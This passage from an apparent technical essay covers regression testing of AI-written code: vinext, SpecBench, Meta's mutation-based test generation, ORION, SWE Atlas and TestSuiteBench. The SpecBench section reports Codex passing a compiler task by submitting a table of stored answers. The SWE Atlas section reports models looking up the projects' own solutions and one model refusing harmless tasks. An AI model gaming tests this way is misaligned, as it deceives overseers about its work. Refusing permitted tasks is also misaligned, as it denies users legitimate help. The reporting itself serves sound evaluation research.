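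Measuring the copied tests' coverage of Next.js itself would have revealed the gap, because the report would have listed the line that raises the error as never run. Line coverage of vinext would not have revealed it, because a test with a valid function runs all three lines of the simplified code. Branch coverage of vinext would have shown that no test tried a file without a valid function, but not what should happen in that case. When both programs can run the same tests, measuring coverage on the original is an easy way to find behavior that the selected tests leave out.

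The project had already fixed the middleware fault when southpolesteve opened the issue. In it, southpolesteve proposed going through every directory of the Next.js suite, including more than 365 for one of its two routing systems. For each directory, someone would read the tests, decide whether they applied to vinext, and either copy the missing ones or record why they didn't apply. Tests of errors and validation would come first because they were the most likely to be missing and the most dangerous to go without.

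### Requests that arrive at the same time

Early vinext also had a problem with sharing data between simultaneous requests. Its tests couldn't reveal this because they sent one request at a time. This made-up server has the same kind of fault:

```python
current_user = None   # one variable for all requests

async def handle(request):
    global current_user
    current_user = request.user
    page = await load(request.path)   # other requests can run here
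    return render(page, current_user)
```

Suppose Ana asks for her account page. The server stores her name and starts loading the page. Before it finishes, Ben's request arrives, and the server replaces her name with his. The server then fills in Ana's page with Ben's details.

To catch the fault, a test has to start Ben's request while Ana's page is still loading, then check both pages. A test that waits for Ana's page before sending Ben's request gets two correct pages. It runs every line of the code, but it would miss the fault even if it compared the pages word for word or sent a thousand more requests the same way. Sending the two requests together may still miss it if Ana's page loads quickly, so a reliable test makes Ana's request wait until Ben's has begun.

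For a server, the input x in the definition of K has to be a set of requests and their arrival times, not a single request. A suite that sends requests one by one leaves nearly all combinations of requests and timings untested.

Copying every Next.js test might not have closed this gap. If a program's design keeps requests apart, its developers have little reason to test that they stay apart, just as nobody tested whether `assert` ran its argument while Bun was written in Zig. Servers of this kind usually keep requests apart with `AsyncLocalStorage`. vinext's *Agent Guidelines*, a file of instructions for agents working on the code, tell them to check how the code uses `AsyncLocalStorage` when debugging pages that the server sends in pieces. The guidelines also list the data that belongs to a single request, such as its address, headers and cookies, and require agents to pass it explicitly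 between two parts of the server that don't share memory.

### How the project changed its procedure

The guidelines also now require agents to search the Next.js suite for related tests before writing any code for a feature or fix. Agents must search for error messages such as "must export" as well as feature names, and look for cases like missing or misspelled exports. They copy any relevant tests they find and add links to the originals. The guidelines give the middleware failure as the reason for the rule.

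For bug fixes, a Next.js test is the "authoritative answer" about correct behavior. According to vinext's guidelines, the project had repeatedly released fixes that made it differ from Next.js because nobody had checked. For instance, one of Next.js's navigation functions deliberately doesn't block addresses that begin with `javascript:`, which an agent could easily mistake for a security hole and "fix". vinext may still differ from Next.js, but only if somebody has chosen and documented the difference.

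vinext has separate code for handling the same request on its development and production servers. Another rule requires an agent that fixes a bug in one server's code to look for it in the others. A test that runs only on the development server is therefore weak evidence about what visitors will get.

While they work, agents run only the test files related to their change. Another system then runs the entire suite on every proposed change, and agents may not merge until it passes. The suite's unit tests take about two minutes.

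A separate proposal in vinext's tracker would automatically compare the functions vinext exports with those of Next.js. The check would fail if a stable function were missing and not listed as a known gap. This would be more systematic than a 52-item checklist, but it would show only that a function with the right name exists, which is what feedthejim had complained about.

The remaining work took much longer than a week. *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* (2026) puts the first beta about 20 weeks after the announcement. During the beta, Cloudflare's documentation recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js on its service, but told owners of existing sites to run a compatibility check first. Version 1.0 followed on September 28, more than seven months after the first commit. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) calls it production-ready and lists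 an automated testing pipeline among the improvements.

The guidelines mention one known difference that feature-by-feature tests are especially likely to miss. A Next.js site can set response headers in a settings file, and its middleware can change headers too. Next.js applies the settings before running the middleware, while vinext did the reverse. A test that uses only one of the two features passes in either order, so only a test that uses both can detect the difference.

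### SpecBench: features tested alone and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) studied this kind of gap experimentally, using a benchmark of 30 tasks in which an agent builds a program from a written specification and some starter code. The programs range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the benchmark's own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

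Each task has two test suites. The agent can see and run the first, which tests the features one at a time. The second is a set of held-out tests that combine the same features. Both suites follow from the specification, which tells the agent that people will use the features together. The benchmark's own version of each program passes both. The team measures the difference between the two results:

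gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several cheaper models. A separate program ran each agent repeatedly and used one of three strategies to choose which version of the code to continue from. There were about 2,000 runs in total.

Nearly all the agents ended up passing almost every visible test, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out results was 43 to 48 points, depending on the strategy. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Further rounds of work did not reliably reduce the gap. These models are now several generations old, and the newest ones would probably do better.

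In one database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, and group rows to calculate totals. One held-out query joins employees to their departments, groups the result by department, and filters the groups. Agents often wrote independent code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. One such program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

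According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The figure in the body of the paper is about 27, and it applies to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grew with size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap for any particular program.

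The larger programs also had thinner test suites for their size. The last column here comes from dividing the benchmark's averages:

| Size of program | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | about 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | about 5 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | about 1 |

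The team didn't scale the visible test suites with the programs, so an agent building one of the largest programs got about as many tests as one building a small program, for far more code. The gap may have grown partly because the tests were sparser for larger programs, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of size itself. Real projects may fare better if their suites grow with their code.

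### Gaming the tests or ordinary failure

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving what it stands for. One of their cases clearly fits that definition. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The program it submitted looked up each test and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search strategy selected the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

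Most of the gap doesn't come from cases like this. The team inspected programs by hand and reports that deliberate exploits were rare and that the most common problem was code with isolated features. They write that the database agents were not deliberately gaming the tests. Joining features together is harder than building them one by one, and an agent can fail at it even when it is trying to do the task properly.

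Some gap would appear even if no one cheated. Suppose a programmer's database handles each of three features correctly in 90% of situations. It passes about 90% of the tests that use one feature. If the failures are independent, a query that uses all three works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the gap is 17 points. If the programmer then fixes only the failures that the visible tests reveal, the visible score rises to 100% and the gap may widen.

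The gap shows that a program falls short of its specification in ways the visible tests missed, but it can't show why. A small gap doesn't show that a program works, since one that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero. Someone has to inspect the code or the agent's actions to establish gaming. "Reward hacking" is a misleading name for the whole quantity, even if the team's definition doesn't require intent.

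The distinction affects what the owner of a test suite should do. A stored table of answers fails as soon as the tests use new inputs, even simple ones. Detecting features that work only in isolation requires tests that combine them, and the team added such tests to the visible suites. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Adding tests to the visible suite can change both scores, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell whether the program improved. Still, the results suggest that a better suite helps an agent that could do the work but didn't know it was necessary, and does less for one that can't do it.

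The study's last example resembles vinext's middleware. In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs that the project took from a well-known compiler test suite. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The project's 900 programs test only that valid code works. The 83.3% overstates how well the compiler does on unfamiliar tests, because about half of the held-out tests came from the suite that the project had used.

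### From new builds to old behavior

SpecBench programs are new, so they have no old behavior to break. When a held-out test fails, the agent has never made that combination work. An agent that edits a mature program starts with combinations that already work, and it preserves most of them just by leaving the code alone. Gaps of 43 to 48 points therefore don't predict how often an agent will cause regressions in an existing project. The agents in *BOBA* changed the same program 20 times in a row, so their results are more direct evidence of how often regressions happen.

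The results are more relevant when an agent replaces a large part of a program. If it rewrites the database's grouping code and the suite tests grouping only on single tables, the new code can fail to group joined tables and still pass every test. vinext is an extreme case because Claude replaced everything and preserved only what it knew about Next.js or what a test required. For a site's owner, any difference from Next.js is a regression, even though no line of Next.js changed.

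SpecBench's own materials would allow a closer experiment. An agent could start from the benchmark's finished version of a program, which passes both suites, and reorganize the program's code while seeing only the visible tests. Every held-out test that failed afterwards would indicate a regression the visible suite missed.

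## Meta: generating mutants and tests for specific kinds of regression

Vinext's developers could look up missing tests in the Next.js suite. Most projects have no second suite to copy from, so someone has to find out what the tests miss and write new ones. Mutation testing can find the gaps, but large companies rarely used it until recently.

One reason is that a large codebase can produce too many mutants to test. Google keeps about two billion lines of code in one repository, and according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), mutating all of it would be infeasible, so Google mutates only the lines developers have just changed. Many mutants made by fixed rules also have little to do with the faults a team worries about, and people can waste time trying to kill equivalent mutants.

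Even when a mutant exposes a gap in testing, someone still has to write the test. In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) report that more than half of over 15,000 mutants survived Facebook's tests. They showed mutants to 26 developers, and all but two agreed that the mutant exposed a lack of testing, but fewer than half would have written or changed a test because of it.

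### From a worry to a test

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now has language models write both the mutants and the tests. Its system is called ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* covers its use in the last two months of 2024 on Android code written in Kotlin, for products such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, did all the writing and judging:

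1. An engineer describes a concern in plain text. It can come from an old bug, a regulation or just a suspicion. In this deployment, the concerns were privacy faults that Meta had found during earlier development.
2. The model reads a class, its tests and an example of such a fault. It then rewrites the class so that the methods contain similar bugs.
3. ACH builds the altered class and runs the existing tests. If a test fails, the suite can already detect the fault, so ACH discards the mutant.
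4. A filter removes mutants that seem equivalent to the original.
5. The model compares the original with the mutant and writes extra tests to tell them apart.
6. ACH keeps a test only if it passes consistently on the original and fails on the mutant. It submits the test for ordinary code review, with the mutant as an example of what the test catches.

For example, if the shop worried about customers losing free delivery, the model could remove `or member` from `fee`. The two original tests miss this mutant, so ACH would keep it and have the model write the test `fee(20, True) == 0` to kill it.

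The numbers shrink quickly from one step to the next:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 |
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Of those, judged not equivalent | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

ACH stopped working on a class once it had one mutant that built and passed the existing tests. Based on a sample checked by hand, Meta's researchers estimate that about 3,897 of the 4,660 mutants behaved differently from the original. That means the existing tests missed a fault the model had introduced in more than a third of the classes. The new tests killed about 15% of these mutants, so more than 3,000 known gaps in the tests remained.

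Of the 571 tests, 277 ran no new lines of code, so a tool that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them. Meta's existing tool of this kind, TestGen-LLM, produced tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5.3% for ACH, but its tests killed only about 2% of the mutants. The mutant comparison favors ACH because the model wrote ACH's tests to kill those mutants.

### Filtering out equivalent mutants

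The filter in step 4 uses the model to judge whether the two versions of a class will always behave identically. To check these judgments, the researchers examined 381 mutants by hand. They measured precision, the share of mutants labeled equivalent that really were, and recall, the share of equivalent mutants that the filter found.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, counting "unsure" as equivalent | 0.79 | 0.47 |
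| Also removing mutants identical to the original | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Also ignoring comments added to the mutant | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row helped so much because the model often described a bug in a comment without creating one. In one mutant, it added a comment that the code would now skip a check for inactive users, but left the code unchanged. When the same model later judged the mutant, it could wrongly conclude from such comments that the behavior had changed. Deleting the comments made the two versions identical, so a plain text comparison could reject the mutant.

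As the researchers point out, the final figures don't show that the model is good at recognizing equivalent programs, because most of its mutants were either obviously different from the original or trivially the same. Mutants made by fixed rules can be harder to judge. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and Shu, 2024) compared language models with older methods on 3,302 pairs of Java methods. The ACH researchers cite a 35% advantage for the language models on a measure that combines precision and recall. A follow-up, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), covers 13 models and adds 1,088 pairs in C.

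Equivalent mutants are less of a problem for ACH than for calculating a mutation score. If the filter misses one, the model wastes computing time trying to write a test that can't exist. Engineers never see that mutant, because they review only tests that have killed a mutant. Wrongly discarding a real fault is worse, since the test for it never gets written, so the filter's precision matters more than its recall.

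### What engineers accepted

In December 2024, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). Of the 175 tests they scored for relevance to privacy, they rated 63 (36%) as possibly or definitely relevant. They accepted tests unrelated to privacy if those tests covered a tricky case or important code. Standards differed between teams. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests and WhatsApp's only 50 of 91, although WhatsApp's rated slightly more of theirs as relevant.

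None of the 63 privacy-relevant tests exposed a fault in Meta's products, because the model invented the faults and each test passes on the current code. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) makes it easy to mistake these tests for privacy defects by presenting ACH as a detection mechanism that helps "catch code that is out of compliance". ACH treats the program's current behavior as correct, so its tests can catch noncompliant code only when a later change introduces it.

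If the program is already wrong, a generated test can hide the mistake. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, give the example of a new product that should start with an empty list of supplier locations. Here are two ways to test it:

```python
locations = Product().supplier_locations()

assert not locations      # passes for [] and also for None
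assert locations == []    # passes only for []
```

If the program wrongly returns `None`, the looser assertion still passes, so the code looks tested. Worse, a generator could write `assert locations is None`, which would record the bug as expected behavior. A model made this kind of mistake with `StringUtils.equals`.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often LLM-generated tests require faulty behavior. They planted faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code, without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests required the faulty behavior, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. In SciPy, one fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary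 call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that expected the error.

Ordinary test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded even the few tests that exposed a fault. Other tests passed only when the fault was present. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault forward through the project's later changes, and at the end 83% to 91% of these tests still passed only with the fault. Every program in the experiment had a planted fault, so these rates don't measure how often tests generated in normal work depend on a bug to pass. They are a good reason for a person to check each test's expected results, as Meta's engineers did. Harman and colleagues think this check may take only seconds.

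### Tests that are meant to fail

ACH writes what Meta calls hardening tests, which pass now and guard against future regressions. A catching test instead fails on a newly submitted change, to show that the change has broken something. If the test passed on the version before the change, it has caught a possible regression. People or automated systems create just-in-time tests when a change is submitted. These can be hardening or catching tests, but Meta's newer system mainly looks for catching tests.

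Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe two ways to produce them. The more elaborate one starts from what the change is supposed to do:

1. A model infers the intention from the code, title and summary of the change.
2. It lists the risks, meaning mistakes that a programmer could make while carrying out that intention.
3. For each risk, it writes a mutant of the old program that contains the mistake.
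4. It writes tests that pass on the old program and fail on the mutant.
5. The system runs those tests on the submitted change. Any that fail are candidate catches.

The simpler method, called "dodgy diff", ignores the intention. It treats the submitted change as a mutant of the old program and looks for any test whose result differs between the old and changed programs.

In the earlier example, the agent raises the delivery charge to 8 and accidentally drops free delivery for members. A model given the intended change might list "members start paying" as a risk and write `fee(20, True) == 0`, which fails on the agent's version and reveals the mistake. The dodgy-diff method might produce `fee(20, False) == 5`, which also fails, but only because the charge was raised on purpose.

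Both methods need a lot of computing, so Meta used them only on changes that another system had flagged as risky. They ran overnight on the previous day's submissions. The researchers compared them with Meta's existing test generators:

| Method | Tests written | Candidate catches | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, new coverage required | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | not given |
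| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| Inferred intention and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

According to the paper's summary, the two new methods produced four times as many candidate catches as hardening tests did. This holds when the hardening tests come from ACH or from TestGen-LLM with the coverage requirement. TestGen-LLM produced more candidate catches without that requirement, which reduces the new methods' combined advantage to about twofold.

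The fourfold figure is for failing tests, most of which failed for harmless reasons. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) applies it to bugs instead. The researchers asked 41 engineers about a suspicious change, and the article misreports that number as the number of issues Meta identified.

### Eight confirmed catches and 33 other reports

Engineers confirmed eight of those 41 reports (19.5%) as real problems. (One passage in the paper gives the number as seven, but the percentage fits eight.) Four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production, two led to defensive code, and engineers abandoned the changes behind the other two. Catching four serious failures in a trial of about six weeks is a good result, although the sample is too small to predict how many a permanent system would prevent.

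Engineers spent some time on the other 33 reports and confirmed no problems from them. Harman and colleagues had proposed a target of at least four true alarms for every false one. The trial produced roughly four false alarms for every true one, even though people had already picked out the most promising candidates.

Becker and colleagues argue that this rate is tolerable because a false alarm takes at most a few minutes to dismiss. Engineers read a short message describing what changed and decide whether they expected it, without having to read the test. This is easy when a condition that used to be true is now false, but much harder when some items in a large data structure have changed order. The system therefore favors reports that an engineer could dismiss quickly.

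Automatic assessors remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. Some apply fixed rules. For example, a failure is probably a false alarm if the test depends on the order of stored values or if a server was down. A change in behavior is more suspicious if the programmer described the work as refactoring, which should preserve behavior. Other assessors are language models that read the test, the failure, the code change and its inferred intention.

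The assessors cut human review by about 70%. The language models were right more than 98% of the time when they confidently dismissed a candidate, but nearly all candidates were false alarms, so a program that dismissed everything would have scored about as well. The researchers acknowledge this and consider the reduction in review the more important result.

It is also unclear how much inferring a change's intention helps to find real bugs, as opposed to producing failing tests. The researchers checked whether their assessors rated changes that reviewers had rejected as more suspicious than accepted ones. Five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction for the dodgy-diff tests, but only one did for the tests based on intention.

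### Telling an intended change from a regression

A catching test can show that behavior changed, but not whether anybody wanted the change. Sometimes a pull request's title is enough to decide. Harman and colleagues imagine a pull request with no description beyond its title, "add location details to lookup query". A generated test that expects the location to be empty passes on the old program and fails on the new one, and the title shows that this failure is intended.

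A real pull request to the video downloader yt-dlp was harder. It was supposed to handle broken Vimeo links in Patreon posts by checking each link before using it. But the programmer passed the links to the checking function in a special format that the function couldn't handle, so it rejected working links too. A tool that tests only the stated purpose will try broken links, which now behave correctly, and miss the regression.

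*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce ORION, a tool that makes a language model write one list of behavior that should change and another of behavior that should stay the same before it writes any tests. For yt-dlp, the second list included extracting videos from working links, and a test of that behavior passed on the old version and failed on the new one. In effect, the second list describes part of D, the inputs on which nothing should change.

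Fu's team tested ORION and other tools on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression. Precision is the share of flagged pull requests that had introduced a regression, and recall is the share of regressions that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ORION with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Testora with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

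Testora also uses the text of a pull request to decide whether a difference is intended. *Testora* (2025) reports that the tool found 19 real problems, and that each pull request took about 12 minutes and cost about $0.003. On 1,459 recent pull requests, ORION found eight bugs that the projects' maintainers confirmed.

The precision figures would be lower in most projects, because far fewer than half of all changes cause a regression. ORION's results imply that it flagged 49 of the 77 bad pull requests and 34 of the 77 clean ones. If one change in 20 were bad and these rates stayed the same, about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Stronger models may be better at separating bad changes from clean ones, but their verdicts will still be guesses when nobody has written down what the user wanted.

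When an agent writes a change, the user's request is usually available, and it is better evidence of intention than a hastily written pull request title. But the agent often writes the description too. If it mistakenly drops free delivery for members and then writes "delivery is now free only for orders of 50 or more", a tool that relies on this description will treat the mistake as intended. Harman and colleagues warn of a similar circularity when one language model summarizes a change and another uses the summary to test it. A checker should therefore compare the behavior with the original request.

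### Keeping tests or throwing them away

Meta (2026) argues that agents strengthen the case for disposable tests. A lasting test has to guard against every possible future change, and it can fail when somebody changes the behavior on purpose. Someone then has to review or update the test, and this work grows as agents submit more changes. A just-in-time test only has to check one change, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards.

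That saves work on the tests, but people still have to judge some of their results. Meta writes that these tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught". In the trial, engineers also had to answer the 33 reports they didn't confirm as bugs, and the researchers read 600 candidate catches by hand while developing the assessors. A company that runs the system on every agent's changes would have many more reports to answer.

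The two kinds of test also help an agent at different times. An agent can run hardening tests while it works and repair what it breaks, as TRAE did with the empty directory, but it can also edit the tests or fit its code to them. Just-in-time tests don't exist until the agent has submitted its change, so they work like held-out tests. If the agent gets the results and tries again, the tests lose some of that advantage unless the system writes new ones for the next attempt.

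The main weakness of disposable tests is that they leave no specification behind. When the next agent edits `fee`, the system has to identify the member rule again, and it may fail to. A lasting test of that rule runs every time, whether or not a model flags the rule as at risk. For important behavior that rarely changes, such as who may see a private message, a lasting test seems well worth some maintenance. Disposable tests make more sense for code whose behavior changes every week, because lasting tests would mostly fail on intended changes.

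In one month, Meta's two methods generated 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed on the submitted change. Becker and colleagues suggest collecting the passing tests for hardening. A person would need to check these tests, as with ACH's, because a test that passes on a faulty change may require the faulty behavior.

The failed tests may be more valuable, because for each one that led to a report, an engineer has already answered a question about it. If the shop's owner confirms that members should still get free delivery, `fee(20, True) == 0` can go into the suite once the agent has repaired its change. If the owner confirms that everyone else should now pay 8, the test that raised the false alarm can be changed to `fee(20, False) == 8`.

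## SWE Atlas and TestSuiteBench: how well agents write the missing tests

Meta built a dedicated system for writing tests and had engineers review the results. A programmer with a thin test suite is more likely to ask a coding agent to add tests before it changes the code than to build such a system. Two benchmarks from 2026 use mutants to measure how good the agent's tests are.

SWE Atlas, which Scale AI published in May, includes 90 test-writing tasks from 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. In each task, the agent gets a working project that lacks some important tests and a request in everyday language. One request asks for five tests of the export feature in paperless-ng, a program for storing scanned documents. Among other things, the tests must check that a second export skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp has changed.

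The agent submits its tests with a list of their names, and passes the task only if they meet three conditions:

1. A language model confirms that the list describes the tests accurately.
2. Every listed test passes on the original program and fails on a mutant. To make the mutant, an engineer replaced the body of the code under test with a stub that raises an error or returns a fixed value.
3. A language model reads the tests and confirms that they cover every mandatory case on a checklist written by engineers.

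The mutants resemble those Descartes makes to find pseudo-tested methods. *SWE Atlas* describes the mutation check as coarse, because tests that fail when a function is missing can still pass when it is subtly changed. The checklist covers finer points, but the model applies it only by reading the tests, and nobody runs them on subtler mutants. Even so, agents passed the checklist less often than the mutation check, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points.

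### A test in which nothing happens

In one task, the code under test is `handle_mail_rule` in paperless-ngx, a successor to paperless-ng. The function applies a user's rule to the messages in a mailbox, for instance by marking them as read, moving them or deleting them. The mutant replaces its whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with two messages that the program had already seen, which in simplified form ended like this:

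```python
result = handle_mail_rule(rule)

assert result == 0
assert call_count == 0
assert len(messages) == 2
```

All three assertions hold for the working function, which doesn't change these messages, and for the mutant, which doesn't change any messages. The mutant fails in both reference test scenarios, where the working function has a visible effect. Marking unread messages as read raises the call count from 0 to 2, and deleting messages reduces the mailbox from three messages to one.

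The benchmark's developers found that in the tests that failed, agents checked what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. The tests that vinext copied from Next.js had a similar gap. This gap matters for preserving behavior because unwanted changes often add behavior, as several incorrect patches in the PatchDiff study did.

GPT-5.4's test is an exception to this pattern, since it does check that something stays unchanged. It would catch a change that made the program process old messages again. But it can't tell a function that correctly does nothing from one that never does anything. A test that mixes old and new messages can:

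```python
# Two messages already seen, one new
handle_mail_rule(rule)
assert processed == ["new message"]
```

The emptied function fails this test because it skips the new message. A function that ignores whether messages are new also fails, because it processes all three messages.

The benchmark's scoring favors such mixed tests. Every listed test has to fail on the mutant. If the stub does nothing, a valid test that checks that nothing happens will pass, and that one pass can fail the whole task. This rule also helps explain why agents that wrote more tests failed the mutation check more often, since each extra test is another chance to fail it. That result is weak evidence that shorter test suites are better.

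### Scores on SWE Atlas

In the original paper, GPT-5.4 had the best test-writing score, 44.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 43.3%. Newer models have done better. These were the top scores on the *SWE Atlas* leaderboard on November 11, 2026, each with a margin of error of five to six points:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.6% |
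| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% |

The leaderboard had no scores yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparisons with older models are imperfect. Scale AI changed the tasks in July because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun looking up the projects' own solutions. Fable 5 also refused some harmless tasks that triggered its security filters, and each refusal counted as a failure.

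### TestSuiteBench: tests from a specification alone

In SWE Atlas, the agent can read the code it is testing, but in *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) it gets only a written specification and must write a complete test suite. The benchmark covers 165 command-line programs written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The typical specification has about 5,600 words, and the typical reference suite has 679 tests.

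Each program has an average of 74 mutants. A coding agent made each mutant by changing the correct program to violate a single requirement, then narrowing the change so that the mutant failed as few other tests as possible. The team discarded a mutant if it passed the intended reference test or failed more than 20% of the unrelated tests. Of the final mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test.

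Ideally, a suite would accept every program that follows the specification and reject every program that doesn't. The benchmark checks suites against only one correct program, so it can fail to detect tests that would reject a different correct program. Tests that fail on that one program don't count toward the mutation score, because a test that always fails would kill every mutant. For the last column of the table below, the same models built the program from the same specification, and the team ran the reference tests on it.

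| Model | Mutation score | Tests that reject the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 3.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 5.7% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 11.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 5.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 21.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

The stronger models evidently understood the specifications, since their programs passed around 90% of the reference tests, but their own tests missed about half or more of the mutants. The paper has no scores for any of the Fable models or for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at their default reasoning effort, though more effort helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at its low setting and 46.5% at its highest.

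The team deliberately made mutants that few tests can detect, and acknowledges that these mutants may not resemble real faults, so Opus 5's score of 55.5% doesn't mean that its tests would miss 44.5% of real regressions. Scores can be much higher on easier tasks. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for 100 small classes, with the code visible to the models. These tests killed 90% to 96% of ordinary rule-based mutants, compared with 88% for tests written by people. However, each figure leaves out classes where the tests didn't run properly, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were better.

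In another respect, TestSuiteBench is easier than real work, because real projects rarely have such thorough specifications. When Egashira's team replaced the specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### The requirements that agents missed

Agents mostly tested the core features but left out combinations of inputs and unusual cases. For example, the `run` command in the code-search tool ast-grep accepts several files, and one mutant ignored the second file. Opus tested the command with two files and killed the mutant, while Sol used only one file and missed it.

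Another ast-grep mutant survived both suites. It failed to find JavaScript `await` expressions when the user gave no path, which makes ast-grep search the current directory. Opus had tested `await` in Python and a different search pattern in JavaScript, always with a named file, but it never tested `await` and JavaScript together. The held-out tests in SpecBench exposed the same weakness in programs that agents had written.

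Some assertions were also too weak. One mutant produced a Zsh script when the user requested one for Elvish, another shell. Opus's test did request an Elvish script, but it checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, so the Zsh script passed.

Part of the problem was that agents wrote too few tests. Sol wrote about 80% fewer than the reference suites contain, and Opus about 9% fewer. Few agents checked their tests by writing mutants, although the instructions didn't forbid it. Opus did so for 33 of the 165 programs and Sol for none. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) made this a regular step by having one agent write mutants to evade another's tests, which improved fault detection by 8.56% over the best earlier method based on language models.

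Combining suites from different companies' models helped only a little. Opus killed 54% of the mutants, and adding the tests from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. If the three models' misses had been unrelated, their combined score would have been about 82% (1 − 0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62). This suggests that tests from a second company's model will miss most of the mutants that the first model's tests missed. The shared misses don't prove that the models write tests in similar ways, because some mutants are probably hard for any tester to kill.

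### When code and tests share a misunderstanding

The agents in TestSuiteBench couldn't copy a mistake from the code, because they never saw any. An agent that edits a program and then writes tests for it can. Suppose it rewrites the delivery function `fee` and takes "free from 50" to mean "free above 50":

```python
def fee(total, member):
    return 0 if total > 50 or member else 5

assert fee(50, False) == 5
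```

The new test passes because it contains the same misunderstanding as the code. If the old suite has no test for an order of exactly 50, the old tests pass too. The new test also makes the wrong charge look deliberate.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how writing code first affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote solutions to short Python problems, and the team kept the wrong solutions that still passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. The model that wrote each faulty solution then wrote tests for the same problem, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the problem description. Tests from the new conversations caught 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14%.

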